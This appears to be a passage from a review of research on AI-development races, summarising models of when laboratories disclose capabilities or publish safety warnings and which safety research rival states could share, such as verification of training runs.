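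Their competitors choose a safety level only once, but information is more useful when developers can keep responding to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to maintain, and *Racing to Ruin* finds that when firms learn about each other later, they push the technology to a more dangerous level before they stop. Developers who want to slow down together therefore have reason to reveal their capabilities, even though doing so could intensify a race in which nobody intends to slow down.

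A safety warning can reveal a laboratory's progress even if it doesn't describe the laboratory's AI system. In Ding's model, a laboratory finds proof of a hazard and decides whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose, so they stay silent more often.

In the model, voluntary warnings still lower the risk of an accident if the laboratory gets no outside reward for them. The laboratory would suffer from an accident too, so it issues a warning only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Publicity or a subsidy can lead it to warn even when the danger is greater. In one example with a moderate reward, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, and the probability of an accident falls by 0.024 percentage points. With a larger reward, the rival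 speeds up after every warning, and the probability rises by 0.077 percentage points.

A confidential channel to defenders works better. When Ding adds this channel to the example with the moderate reward, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings and the probability of an accident falls by 0.159 points. Such a channel suits a software flaw that a few companies can fix, but is less suitable for a general safety method, because every developer, including the rivals, has to know a method to use it.

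### Safety research that rival states can share

No national regulator can make a foreign developer adopt a safety method. A government can offer to share the method, but sharing may help a rival country in other ways. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares four areas of safety research by the risks of rivals working on them together, such as advancing dangerous capabilities or leaking sensitive information.

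Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities are a difficult case, because the people who write them need to know which information would help someone build a weapon. The paper finds verification methods and shared protocols more suitable. Verification methods let one side check, for example, whether the other's data centres are running a larger training run than an agreement allows. These methods do little to improve a model, and each side gains most when the other has them too. They could therefore avoid both halves of the adoption dilemma, if governments want an agreement that needs verifying.

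A capability gain matters more between states than between companies in one country, because it could change who is able to use a dangerous technology. Stafford and colleagues find that when two states are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A shared safety method that also helped the state that is behind catch up could remove that restraint.
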